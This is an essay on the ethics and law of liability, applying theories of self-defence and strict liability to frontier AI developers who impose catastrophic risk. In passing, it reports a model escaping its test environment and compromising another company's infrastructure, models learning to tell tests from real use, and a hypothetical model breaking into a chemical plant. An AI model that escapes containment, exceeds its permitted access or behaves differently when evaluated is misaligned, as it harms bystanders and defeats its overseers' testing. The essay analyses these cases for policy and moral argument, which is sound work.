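# What Those Who Impose Technological Risk Can Fairly Be Made to Bear: Compensation, Insurance, Precautions and Regulation

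## Liability, permissible risk and the four burdens

Driving, blasting and running a chemical plant all put bystanders at some risk, however carefully people do them. Moral philosophers ask what others may fairly demand of those who impose such risks, and they have worked out much of their answer while writing about self-defence. *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan 2005) describes a case that recurs in that work. A driver keeps her car in good repair and always drives alertly, but one day freak circumstances send the car out of control toward a pedestrian. It will kill him unless he blows it up, with her inside, using an explosive he happens to be carrying.

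Most of the argument concerns the second or two in which the car is veering, but we can also ask what others may do to the driver before and after. Before she sets out, the state could make her pass a test, service her brakes and buy insurance. While the car is veering, the pedestrian could use defensive force, which means harming someone to stop a threat for which that person is supposedly responsible. Afterwards, if he survives with a broken leg, he could ask her to pay for it.

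McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver, though many philosophers disagree. Oddly, as he points out, if the car had only injured the pedestrian, the driver would have owed him nothing in tort law, the branch of private law that deals with injuries, because courts make drivers pay only when they were careless. So on McMahan's view, the pedestrian may kill a blameless driver even though the law would not make her pay for injuring him. He suspects that the law should change, though he grants that making careful drivers pay might have bad effects. One might equally suspect that her responsibility is a decent reason to make her pay but a poor reason to kill her.

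The same question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and Eastland expects fights over who pays (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). A developer may resemble the careful driver because it does something useful and takes care, but might still cause a disaster.

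### What it means to be liable

Lawyers often use "liability" for a legal duty to pay. For philosophers of self-defence, a person is morally liable to a harm or cost when her situation means that others may impose it on her without wronging her, though she would normally have a right against it. Steel's *Defensive and Remedial Liability* adopts this definition from the philosopher Jonathan Quong and applies it to financial costs as well as bodily harm. Someone who attacks you with a knife is liable in this sense, so you do not wrong him by knocking him down, and he has no claim on you for his bruises.

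Liability is one of two common justifications for harming people against their will. The other is that the harm is the lesser evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) illustrates the difference with a case in which an engineer diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it kills one workman. The workman has done nothing to lose his right to life, but the engineer overrides that right to save the five. This is why many people think that people harmed on such grounds have a claim to compensation. A government might likewise burden an AI developer that was not liable, simply because the public stood to gain so much, but the developer could then reasonably ask the government for compensation.

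A duty to compensate is an obligation to make good a loss, whereas liability concerns what others may do to you. Steel gives a case in which you may have the duty without being liable. A stranger lets you break his arm so that you can escape serious harm. You have not wronged him, but gratitude may well require you to offer him something. Nobody may force you to, because forced gratitude is worth little or nothing. So showing that an AI developer ought to pay its victims is not enough to show that a court may seize the money.

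McMahan holds the careful driver liable even though she is not at fault. The literature calls someone like her a minimally responsible agent. *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (Bazargan 2016) uses the nearly identical term "minimally responsible threatener" for someone who bears some responsibility for an objectively wrongful threat, but too little to be culpable.

Liability also differs from punishment. If a person deserves to suffer, there is a reason to make her suffer even when no other harm is at stake. On McMahan's account in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, liability arises only when some harm is unavoidable and the question is who should bear it. So if the driver's car swerves back onto the road by itself, the pedestrian may not throw anything. The law makes a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, a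 criminal court may jail an offender or order a fine payable to the state, whereas the usual remedy in tort is a payment to the injured person, who also has to bring the case.

### Permissible on the evidence, wrong on the facts

The usual explanation of how a blameless driver can still threaten the pedestrian unjustly relies on a distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* sets out. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts, including how it turns out. It is permissible in the evidence-relative sense if it would be permissible assuming the truth of whatever the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe. The driver's trip was permissible on her evidence but wrong on the facts, because nobody who knew that the car would run a man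 down could justify taking it out that evening.

Her trip is also a type of activity that people know is dangerous. Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, calls an activity risk-imposing if, on the evidence, it is permissible only for those who meet certain duties of care.

Necessity and proportionality limit what anyone may do even to a liable person. Necessity rules out a harm when a less harmful means would achieve the same aim. If you can stop a killer by breaking his arm, you may not shoot him dead. Proportionality rules out a harm that is too great for the aim or for the person's share of responsibility. You may not kill someone to avoid a slap, even if there is no other way to avoid it.

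Both conditions also apply to money. Making a developer spend $30 million on a safeguard is unnecessary if one costing $10 million would work as well, and closing a company to prevent a trivial loss is disproportionate. But which option counts as "least harmful" depends partly on who suffers the harm. McMahan describes a victim who can stop her attacker either by breaking his arm or in a way that breaks a bystander's finger. She should break the attacker's arm, even though that is the worse injury, because he is liable and the bystander is not. Similarly, even if taxpayers could install a safeguard for slightly less than the developer could, that would not settle who should pay for it.

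Steel uses the two conditions to explain why it is usually easier to justify taking someone's money than injuring her. Suppose you could stop a man from breaking your finger only by killing him. You would have to put up with the broken finger, but you could then make him pay for it. Losing money is less serious than being killed or injured, and a court can nearly always collect it without hurting anyone. Steel adds that this holds only up to some value, so it may not hold when the sums run to billions.

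### Four burdens, before and after

The lesser burdens that might replace force are paying for precautions, carrying insurance, accepting regulation and paying compensation. Of these, only compensation requires an accident to have happened first.

A precaution takes money, time or performance from the person who must adopt it. She bears that burden every year, including years in which no accident would have happened without it. In return, an accident becomes less likely or less severe, and of these effects only this one helps people who would otherwise have died.

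Insurance replaces a small chance of an enormous bill with a regular, predictable premium, and it ensures that money is available when victims need it. It does not itself prevent harm, although an insurer that can check on its customers may press them to be careful.

Regulation reduces a company's discretion. A regulator may demand test results, send inspectors or forbid a release, and the company may mind the loss of control far more than the cost of the paperwork. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) treats regulation and lawsuits as two ways of controlling the same accident risks. A regulator can act before anyone has been harmed and can sue.

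Most people who impose a risk never have to pay compensation, but those who do may lose everything. Two equally careful drivers can make the same journey on the same night and finish with bills of zero and half a million dollars. How often people have to pay depends on the legal rule. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* contrasts driving with blasting. Drivers have a duty not to injure people carelessly, while someone who blasts with dynamite has a duty not to injure people at all, and must pay for the harm however careful he was. This second rule is strict liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one causes whether or not one was at fault. Whether an AI developer is morally liable in the sense above is a separate question.

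The timing matters for two reasons. First, compensation can reach the families of the dead but not the dead themselves, so a policy that relied on it alone would leave out the people with the most to lose. Second, the timing makes it harder to derive all the burdens from the ethics of self-defence. McMahan's argument about the driver begins from a threat of unjust harm to a particular pedestrian, and a driver who gets home safely has posed no such threat. Her trip was permissible on the evidence and on the facts, but the state still makes her buy insurance and service her brakes like everyone else. Either liability can arise from imposing a risk that never materialises, or burdens of this kind need some other ground. The second option has precedents, since some philosophers count people as liable to taxation even though earning an income forfeits no right.

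### A developer that cannot pay in full

One example will serve for all four burdens. It is invented, with figures picked for easy arithmetic, and it estimates no real company's risk.

- A frontier AI developer has assets of $40 billion.
- In any given year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model causes an accident that kills 200 people.
- Total losses from the accident, the deaths included, would be $100 billion.
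- A precaution costing $30 million a year would halve the chance, to 1 in 2,000.

The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $100 million a year. The precaution cuts this to $50 million and costs $30 million a year. Society gains $20 million a year on average, so the precaution is worth taking if these are all the costs and benefits. This calculation does not determine who should pay. The expected loss is also far from the loss in any actual year. In 999 years out of 1,000 there is no accident, and in the other year someone has to cover a loss of $100 billion.

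Even if the developer handed over everything it owned, $60 billion of the loss would remain with the victims or with whoever came to their aid. The legal term for such a party is judgment-proof, which *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) defines as being unable to pay in full the amount for which a court has found one liable. The paper gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm.

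The risk is also mostly one-sided. Two motorists on the same road endanger each other about equally, and philosophers and lawyers call such risks reciprocal. The 200 people in the example pose no comparable danger to the developer, and some of them may never have used its model.

The accident far exceeds the threshold for a catastrophe in California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), under which a foreseeable and material risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned in the prospectus for its share offering that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The probability is the least certain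 figure. The US government already requires an exercise in which insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants it to do the same for severe AI risks.

Finally, the example assumes that the developer may run its model. On Burri's account, a dangerous activity is permissible if it serves a morally valuable end and people manage its dangers by meeting standards of care, and the example stipulates that the developer meets both conditions. The example doesn't specify whether those standards include the $30 million precaution, but if they do, a developer that skips it no longer counts as careful.

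If the activity were impermissible, the developer's first duty would be to stop. Suppose it released a model despite good evidence that it could not control the model. Full insurance would not make the release permissible, just as being insured does not make it permissible to drive drunk. Others could blame the developer, and its victims could sue for negligence without relying on strict liability. McMahan thinks liability increases with culpability, so heavier burdens would also be proportionate.

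## Deciding whether a developer is responsible for the risk

Suppose the developer in the example takes every reasonable precaution, but the accident that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year still happens. Its model, running unattended on a long task, breaks into the control system of a chemical plant and releases a gas that kills 200 people. Is the developer responsible for those deaths, as McMahan thinks the careful driver is responsible for threatening the pedestrian, or is the developer just one of their many causes?

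According to Burri, McMahan and like-minded philosophers consider an agent responsible for an outcome if, when she acted, she was of sound mind, was in control of what she was doing, and could foresee that her action might lead to that kind of outcome.

The control condition is easier to apply to the developer than the foreseeability condition. Although nobody there told the model to attack a plant, the developer controls its decisions to train the model, release it and keep it running. Similarly, McMahan doesn't think the driver is excused because her car veers out of control, since she was in control when she decided to take it out.

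### Surprising harms and conceivable harms

Burri compares the driver with a homeowner, invented by the philosopher Judith Thomson, who comes home at nine every evening and flips the light switch in his hallway. One evening, through an extraordinary series of coincidences, flipping it will cause a lightning flash in a nearby house and kill his neighbour. McMahan's side holds that the driver is responsible for the threat she poses and the homeowner is not, because only she could foresee harm. Burri worries that neither obvious meaning of "foresee" distinguishes the two cases.

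If a harm is foreseeable only when it would come as no surprise, then neither the driver going to the cinema nor the person lighting the hallway caused a foreseeable harm. Both would rightly have been astonished to learn that they were about to kill someone. If they had expected to, they would have had to stay at home or leave the light off, since neither a trip to the cinema nor a lit hallway is worth a life. The harms that don't surprise us are those caused by drunk, sleepy or texting drivers, and we blame those drivers. So on this reading only people at fault are responsible, which defeats the purpose of a theory about blameless people.

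If every conceivable harm counts as foreseeable, the harm was foreseeable to both the driver and the developer, because we can always make up a story in which an innocent act ends in disaster. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended a similarly broad form of responsibility, which people acquire simply by causing something through a voluntary act. But Burri points out that Honoré thought little followed from it, and that an apology would often be enough if the conduct wasn't socially undesirable. Such responsibility is a poor basis for killing a driver or charging a developer $40 billion.

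American legislators have faced a similar choice. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier version of New York's frontier AI bill covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. That wording would exclude an accident with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year. California's legislators instead wrote "foreseeable and material risk", and by the summer of 2026 New York and Illinois had virtually identical definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This wording can cover improbable disasters, but it leaves open what counts as "foreseeable".

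### Why a numerical cut-off fails

Perhaps the driver differs from the homeowner only in the size of the risk. We could then call an activity foreseeably dangerous if an hour of it has more than a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming an innocent person. Burri applies this threshold to dog-walking. Even if dog-walkers as a group exceed it, an experienced owner with a gentle dog may not, and her risk also depends on the breed, the route and whether she uses a leash. She is very unlikely to have data that detailed, so she can't tell whether she is doing the sort of thing that might make her liable, yet the theory bases her responsibility on her choice to do it.

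Often there is no correct number for her to find. The most useful way to define a risk independently of anyone's beliefs is to count how often harm has occurred in some comparable group, which statisticians call a reference class. Experienced walkers of gentle dogs may have had one accident rate in 2018 and a different one from 2008 to 2018. Someone who walked her dog in 2018 belongs to both groups, and nothing about her walk determines which rate applies to her. She could check whether most of the plausible groups exceed the limit, but she would need good data on all of them.

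Choosing a reference class is harder for frontier models than for dogs. The class might be every model ever released, only this developer's models, or only models capable of breaking into a chemical plant. Most models in the first class are too weak to do that, and the last class may have very few members and hardly any history. The example's figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented. Häggström (2025) says in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that no reliable estimates exist of the probability that releasing a new model will end in catastrophe.

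### Duties of care as the test

Burri's solution, which doesn't use a number, is to define the activities that foreseeably impose risk as those that come with duties of care. We learn over time which activities these are. We may notice a pattern, such as people who experiment with chemicals at home repeatedly setting fire to their backyards, or we may understand the reactions that start the fires. Driving comes with duties of care, but flipping a light switch doesn't. The duties also serve as a warning, because a driver who has to take precautions has reason to think they won't remove all the danger.

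The test also requires that the harm come from a danger that some of those duties exist to guard against. Suppose you drive past a house at a moderate speed, and your engine noise startles a recovering heart patient on his porch and gives him a heart attack. Burri doesn't think you are responsible. You caused the harm while engaged in a risk-imposing activity, but drivers take care to avoid things like collisions. A heart attack caused by ordinary engine noise is as much a freak event as the lightning.

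### Which AI dangers pass

Developers already take precautions against some dangers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated plans that year for managing the risks of their most capable models. The companies' security analyses indicated that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. The evidence about cyberattacks, like the evidence about the backyard fires, comes from actual incidents, whereas the precautions against biological weapons rest on tests of what a model might help someone do.

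Models have also broken into computer systems without a criminal directing them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that incident, a developer can hardly claim that such a break-in is unforeseeable.

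Public authorities worry about much the same dangers. California's legislature, in the findings that open its act (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), called for "careful diligence and reasonable precaution" and named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It added that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice requires developers always to assess those three dangers, along with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and harmful manipulation.

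The chemical plant accident therefore passes both parts of Burri's test. People may run a frontier model only if they take care, and that care is partly meant to stop models from breaking into other people's systems. The test doesn't require anyone to have thought of this particular plant. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly accepts that, in law, failures of alignment, in which a model does things its developer never intended, may be foreseeable as a class even if no single failure is. But it warns that this doesn't tell a court how to divide the fault among several parties. Burri's test doesn't either, since the developer and the business that left the model unattended might both pass it. She also thinks that passing it justifies making someone pay only if further conditions hold.

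Suppose the model correctly told 200 people about an earlier train home, and the train derailed and killed them all. They would have lived if they had never asked, but the developer is no more responsible than the driver whose engine startled the heart patient, because nobody checks a model's timetable answers to protect people from derailments. The developer could be responsible if the people had died because the model made something up. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that if fabrication is a calculable result of a model's design and input, it is a foreseeable engineering risk.

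Misuse is harder to judge because another person chooses to do the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that developers might argue that this person's act broke the chain of causation. That argument looks weak when the act is what the safeguards were supposed to prevent. A pharmacist who has to lock up opioids can't call a theft unforeseeable. Still, Burri chose the light switch case over a similar one of McMahan's because it has no second wrongdoer who might sway our judgment, so she leaves open how much difference a second wrongdoer makes.

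OpenAI is disputing foreseeability in a Florida court, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. On Burri's test, the first argument would matter little, since the driver didn't know which pedestrian she would endanger either. Whether OpenAI had a duty to guard against users planning violence matters more.

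A developer might also object that its duties are too vague for the test. Burri first describes the duties as "relatively well-defined", but duties in AI often aren't. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus and says that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Brookings, however, expects California's definition of catastrophic risk to give courts and regulators a duty of care they can evaluate.

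The vagueness probably matters less here than it seems to. Burri wants people to be able to recognise a risk-imposing activity before they start it, and a developer that has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks has clearly recognised one. Vague duties cause more trouble when someone has to judge whether the developer did enough.

### Dangers nobody has found

Burri imagines that breathing in someone else's bad breath causes lung cancer, but that doctors have no evidence of it yet. Talking to people would then be dangerous, but nobody could reasonably recognise a duty to avoid it, and Burri wouldn't count talking as foreseeably risk-imposing. An AI model might similarly harm its users in a way no scientist had reason to suspect.

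Developers differ somewhat from the talker, though, because they know their lists of dangers are incomplete. Häggström notes that people keep discovering new capabilities in frontier models for many months after release. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers have a duty to find out about possible harms, and that they breach it by not knowing, even if no harm occurs. A developer couldn't avoid this duty by designing a system that kept it from learning about harms. The paper's proposals include monitoring users in aggregate for patterns of harm that emerge over long interactions.

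This closes a loophole but could bring the dilemma back. If developers had a duty to guard against every unknown danger, that duty would cover the source of any harm, and "foreseeable" would again mean "conceivable". The obvious remedy is to limit the duty to dangers that a reasonable search would find. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* notes that the law on people who manage others' affairs usually does this, but concedes that people can dispute what is reasonable.

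A developer that never ran the tests would then be responsible for the risks those tests would have revealed. A developer that searched properly and found nothing would not be responsible, and the victims would need some other ground for compensation. But *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that once safety logs and risk assessments are available, a developer has a duty to act on them. So if the logs show a new pattern of harm in March, the developer can't call that harm unforeseeable in September.

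### The company and the people in it

Burri's conditions were written for individual people, and a company cannot literally have a sound mind. The nearest equivalent is a working procedure for collecting evidence, weighing it and stopping a release if necessary. Large developers in California must publish how they review their risk assessments when they decide whether to deploy a model, so they should at least have such a procedure in writing.

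A company might meet the conditions for responsibility even when nobody inside it does. Suppose one team knows the model can break into industrial systems, and another knows customers leave it running overnight. Neither team alone can foresee an accident, but the company has both facts and could have had someone put them together.

Plaintiffs have sued a wider range of parties, though being sued doesn't make a party responsible. Matthew and Maria Raine sued over the death of their son Adam, and their *First Amended Complaint* lists as defendants three OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) lists only OpenAI companies and Altman.

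Häggström treats OpenAI's release of GPT-5 as Altman's own choice. An executive who can stop a release and knows what the tests found has control and foresight, so he can be responsible alongside the company. An engineer may foresee just as much but usually controls only her own work, so she is less likely to be responsible for the release unless she hid a bad test result.

Most investors have neither control nor foresight. Someone saving for a pension may not even know that she owns shares in the developer. If the developer pays out its entire $40 billion, her shares become worthless, but she bears that loss as a part owner, not because of anything she did. An investor who sits on the board and pushes for an early release is more like an executive.

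### When the developer was careless

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer took care. If it didn't, it is at fault, and holding it responsible doesn't require a theory of responsibility without fault. The Raines allege that Altman brought forward the release of GPT-4o to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that he personally overruled his safety team and that months of testing shrank to one week. If these allegations are true, Altman resembles a driver who skipped the brake check because she was running late, and both he and the company would be at fault.

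Carelessness isn't always so blatant. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* mentions a formula, which some scholars use and others dispute, under which someone is negligent if P × L > B. For a single precaution, we can take P as how much it reduces the probability of an accident, L as the loss from the accident, and B as the cost of the precaution. In the example, the precaution reduces the expected loss by $50 million a year (P × L) and costs $30 million (B), so a developer that skips it is negligent under this formula.

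But suppose the developer's lawyers find a reference class in which the annual chance without the precaution was only 1 in 2,000. Halving that chance saves $25 million a year, so skipping the precaution is no longer negligent. Burri can decide who is responsible without putting a number on the risk, but anyone who uses this formula to decide who is at fault needs a number and so faces the reference class problem again.

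A developer might try to avoid this calculation by pointing out that it followed industry practice. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* accepts that defence only if the practice withstands "logical scrutiny". *Operational Agency* notes that once radio receivers were available, tugboat operators had a duty to monitor weather warnings, whatever other operators did. Similarly, a developer still has a duty to use a cheap, effective safeguard even if every other developer skips it.

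Häggström would find all of this too lenient. He puts the current risk that AI wipes out humanity well into double-digit percentages, much higher than the example assumes. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything. If he is right, careful testing doesn't make a release permissible, and the developers are already at fault.

Even a careless developer isn't responsible for everything that follows. If it skipped its tests for biological weapons, it is at fault for skipping them, but not responsible for the derailed train. Burri notes that tort law similarly makes a careless person pay only for harms within the risk that made her conduct careless.

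## Whether responsibility without fault supports force, costs or both

On Burri's test, a developer that took every reasonable precaution can still be responsible when its model releases gas from a chemical plant. That responsibility might entitle other people to use force against it, make it pay, do both or do neither. McMahan began with force, which is the hardest to justify against someone who isn't to blame. Other philosophers have since asked whether someone liable to force must also be liable to pay, and vice versa.

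### Why a blameless driver might lose her protection

McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the careful driver because she chose to drive for her own ends, knowing that she might lose control of the car. The pedestrian's walk put nobody else in danger, though he too could have prevented the accident by staying at home.

The philosopher Michael Otsuka takes a similar view of people who deliberately harm someone they mistake for a threat. In the usual example, a murderer has escaped near a remote house, and his identical twin, unaware of this, knocks on the door because his car has broken down. The resident reasonably takes him for the murderer and tries to shoot him. Otsuka thinks she is liable to be killed. Bazargan reports that Otsuka sees nothing unfair in this, because she had rational control over an act as dangerous as shooting at someone, and that person turned out to be innocent.

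Thousands of other drivers took the same risk as the careful driver that evening and got home safely. McMahan argues in *Self-Defense Against Morally Innocent Threats* that it is no more unfair for her alone to lose her right to life than for some gamblers to leave a casino with losses while others leave with winnings. He grants that the complaint of unfairness would be stronger if the question were who should compensate the pedestrian, because all the drivers could share that cost, whereas they can't share a death.

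McMahan admits that the moral difference between the driver and the pedestrian is fairly slight. It determines who should be harmed only because one of them has to bear all the harm. If the pedestrian could save himself by injuring the driver and accepting a minor injury of his own, McMahan thinks he might have to do that rather than kill him. In a similar example, a blameless attacker is about to break your arm. You could escape unharmed by breaking both of his arms, or you could break only one and suffer a broken finger, and arguably you should do the second.

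McMahan's reasoning gives a clear answer in the pedestrian's case but a less clear one in the developer's, because financial losses can nearly always be divided. It suggests that the developer should bear more of the $100 billion than the victims do, but not obviously all of it.

### Ferzan's objection

McMahan had noticed that his theory would let a pedestrian kill a driver he couldn't sue. In her reply, "Can't Sue; Can Kill" (2009), the law professor Kimberly Ferzan made this an objection. Killing people is much harder to justify than suing them, so she finds it strange that the conditions for killing should be looser.

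She also doubts that choosing to drive is enough to justify killing the driver. Suppose the car swerves toward another motorist. Both chose to drive and ran the same risks, so it is unclear why one may kill the other. McMahan replied that luck can decide between people who impose risks on one another. Either way, the objection does little to help a frontier AI developer, because the people near the chemical plant pose no comparable risk to it.

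Ferzan then compares the driver's freak breakdown with a sudden psychotic episode. McMahan doesn't hold people responsible for what they do during such an episode, but Ferzan sees no good reason to treat the two events differently, since either can happen in the course of ordinary life in society. She concludes that McMahan's theory is "just a line in the sand between innocents". But it seems to matter that the driver could have avoided the risk by not driving, since nobody has a similar way to avoid the risk of a psychotic episode. A developer has even more choice than the driver, because it decides whether to train a model, release it and keep it running.

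Ferzan (2012), in *Culpable Aggression*, argues that only culpable people are liable to defensive force. Her main case is an aggressor who intends to kill purposefully, knowingly or recklessly and has no justification or excuse. A defender may kill as many culpable aggressors as he needs to and owes them no compensation, and third parties may help him but not the aggressors. These consequences are severe, so it is understandable that she reserves them for people at fault.

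This view doesn't necessarily require the pedestrian to stand still and die. In *Causation, Culpability and Liability*, Tadros cites Ferzan for the position that the driver and the pedestrian may each attack the other. He also points out that her definition of culpability excludes negligence. So neither a careful developer nor one that carelessly overlooked the $30 million precaution would be liable to force.

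Ferzan's objection is weak where it relies on the fact in her title, because whether you can sue a blameless person depends on what she was doing. You can sue a careful blaster, for example, but not a careful driver. Bazargan suspects that the law exempts careful drivers because driving is so useful, even to people who don't own cars, and not because it has a general policy of exempting the blameless. In *Culpability and Compensation*, Steel says it is almost undeniable that someone can have to pay compensation in English private law without being morally culpable. So the objection shows that McMahan's theory fits badly with the law on driving, but not that liability always requires fault.

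### The cabin and the dock

Ferzan's objection rests on the thought that a person who has done everything morally required of her can't fairly lose any of her protection. Bazargan answers with the example of a hiker who is injured in a remote area through no fault of her own and is losing blood fast. Nobody is home at the only cabin nearby, so she breaks in, bandages her wounds and calls for help. She did the right thing, but she still owes the owner for the window and the bandages. Bazargan allows that this may be unfair to her, but thinks it would be more unfair to leave the owner to pay. He also supposes that they live in a failed state, so no public fund can pay instead.

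Bazargan cites a real case with the same structure, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). During a violent storm, the crew of a steamship kept it tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, and replaced the ropes as they gave way. The waves threw the ship against the dock, which suffered $500 of damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court made the ship's owner pay, even though it thought the crew had acted prudently.

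If the hiker and the shipowner owe money for acts that were right, then being blameless doesn't by itself exclude liability. Anyone who thinks it does must accept that the hiker may refuse to pay for the window, which is hard to believe.

The cases don't prove much more than this, as Bazargan recognises. The hiker and the crew each deliberately saved something valuable at someone else's expense. The developer never chose to release the gas and gained nothing from the release. We could therefore think of the hiker's debt as payment for goods she took and still doubt that a careful developer owes anything for an accident.

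Another of Bazargan's examples is closer to the developer's case. Someone sets off legal fireworks in his backyard with every reasonable precaution, and a stray rocket hits a passer-by in the eye. Bazargan says only that it isn't obvious that the victim can't sue. To extend the conclusion about the cabin to the fireworks, we need a reason why the person who took the risk should pay when it goes wrong. The usual reason is fairness, which Burri challenges.

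### Paying without being liable to force

The cabin case also seems to support Ferzan's view. The owner may charge the hiker afterwards, but he would not have been justified in using force to keep her out if he had been at home. McMahan draws the same conclusion about a hiker who burns a cabin's furniture to survive a snowstorm. So a person can be liable to pay without being liable to force, and the same may be true of the careful driver and the careful developer.

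Bazargan thinks the comparison between the hiker and the driver fails. The hiker's break-in is right even in light of all the facts, so stopping her would prevent something that ought to happen. The driver's trip is permissible only relative to her evidence, so stopping her car prevents nothing worthwhile. This seems correct, but it only removes one possible reason for protecting the driver and doesn't show that she is liable.

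An opponent might say that force requires fault because force injures people's bodies, while compensation only takes their money. Bazargan replies that taking money can injure people too. Suppose I negligently injure both of us, and we both need expensive surgery. I can afford mine, but you can't afford yours. A court could plausibly make me pay for your operation even if that left me unable to pay for my own and permanently injured.

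Bazargan describes the injurer in this example as not culpable, although he was negligent. That is fair in an argument against Ferzan, who doesn't count negligence as culpable. But many people think negligence is a fault, and they can accept the verdict about the surgery while denying that a careful person should ever be treated the same way.

Bazargan also considers whether his view would let a court transfer the injurer's kidney to someone whose kidney he had destroyed. It wouldn't, because using a person's body as a resource is much harder to justify than damaging it to stop him from hurting someone. So Bazargan accepts that force and compensation differ morally, but he denies that fault has anything to do with the differences.

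One can still hold that force requires fault but payment doesn't. For a developer facing a bill, this disagreement matters less than it may seem, because blamelessness rules out neither burden on Bazargan's view and only force on his opponent's. The developer escapes both only if all liability requires fault, and anyone who believes that has to explain why the hiker seems to owe a debt without being at fault.

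### A cap based on degree of responsibility

Bazargan thinks the careful driver is liable to some harm, but not to being killed. On his view, the most harm a person can be liable to is the unjust harm she would otherwise cause, multiplied by her percentage of moral responsibility for it. She may be liable to less, because necessity still applies. If a painful pinch would stop her, she is liable to nothing worse.

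Suppose the developer in the example is 5% responsible for the accident, though nobody has a method for measuring such a share. If the rule applies to money, it caps the developer's liability at 5% of the $100 billion loss, or $5 billion. Without the cap, the victims could take all $40 billion of the developer's assets, so the cap raises their uncompensated losses from $60 billion to $95 billion. The cap stops mattering if the developer's responsibility reaches 40%, because its liability would then equal its total assets.

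Bazargan can still allow the pedestrian to kill the driver despite the cap. If nothing less will save him, killing her is the lesser evil, because she is liable to substantial harm and he is liable to none. Tadros reaches a similar verdict. He finds it equally hard to accept that killing the driver doesn't wrong her at all and that she isn't liable to any harm.

A court might try to justify taking the developer's remaining $35 billion in the same way, but the argument is weaker for money because a government can spread a loss, while the pedestrian has only two options. Divided among 340 million Americans, $95 billion is about $280 each, and it is hard to argue that taking the money from the developer is clearly a lesser evil than that. People who suffer a loss to prevent a greater evil also tend to have a claim to compensation, so the developer could ask for its $35 billion back.

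The cap could instead apply only to force. Bazargan's formula does describe harming someone before she harms anyone else. But the hiker's case is then a difficulty for him, because she pays for the whole window, not 5% of it. If acting permissibly greatly reduces the driver's responsibility, it should reduce the hiker's too.

Bazargan could answer that the hiker broke the window deliberately. He already thinks that the resident with the gun is more responsible than the driver, because the resident means to kill. But to the extent that the hiker owes her full debt because she acted intentionally, she is a poor model for the developer, which causes harm only by accident.

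The cap also differs from the way courts divide damages between several wrongdoers, where the percentages normally add up to 100. Bazargan's 5% compares the developer with someone fully responsible for the same harm, so there may be nobody responsible for the other 95%. Somebody still has to bear that part of the loss, and the victims have no responsibility for the harm.

Bazargan describes a simpler rule on which the more responsible party bears whatever harm is necessary to spare the other, however small her responsibility. He calls it draconian, since it would let people kill anyone who was even slightly responsible for a lethal threat. The rule seems much less draconian when the harm is financial. We could therefore limit the force people may use against a blameless person without limiting the compensation she owes, though we would need a reason other than the cabin case for treating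 money differently. The amount she would owe in full compensation depends on how we measure the loss.

### Whether defence and compensation have the same basis

Steel argues more generally that the facts that make a person liable to defensive force are the same as, or very similar to, those that make her liable to court-ordered compensation. The argument appears in a 2021 draft of a chapter that Oxford University Press published in 2023.

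Suppose you are about to take my bag, and I grab your arm to stop you. If I'm too slow and you run off with it, I may still trip you into a hedge. My reason is the same, because the bag is still mine. Or suppose you are about to inject me with a poison that has a 75% chance of killing me, and I can stop you only by breaking your arm. If you have already injected me, and I can reach the antidote only by breaking your arm, I seem to have much the same reason to break it.

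Compensation often works like the antidote. If someone shoots you in the leg, the damages may cover treatment to prevent arthritis. In the running example, compensation could likewise pay to treat people the gas injured but didn't kill.

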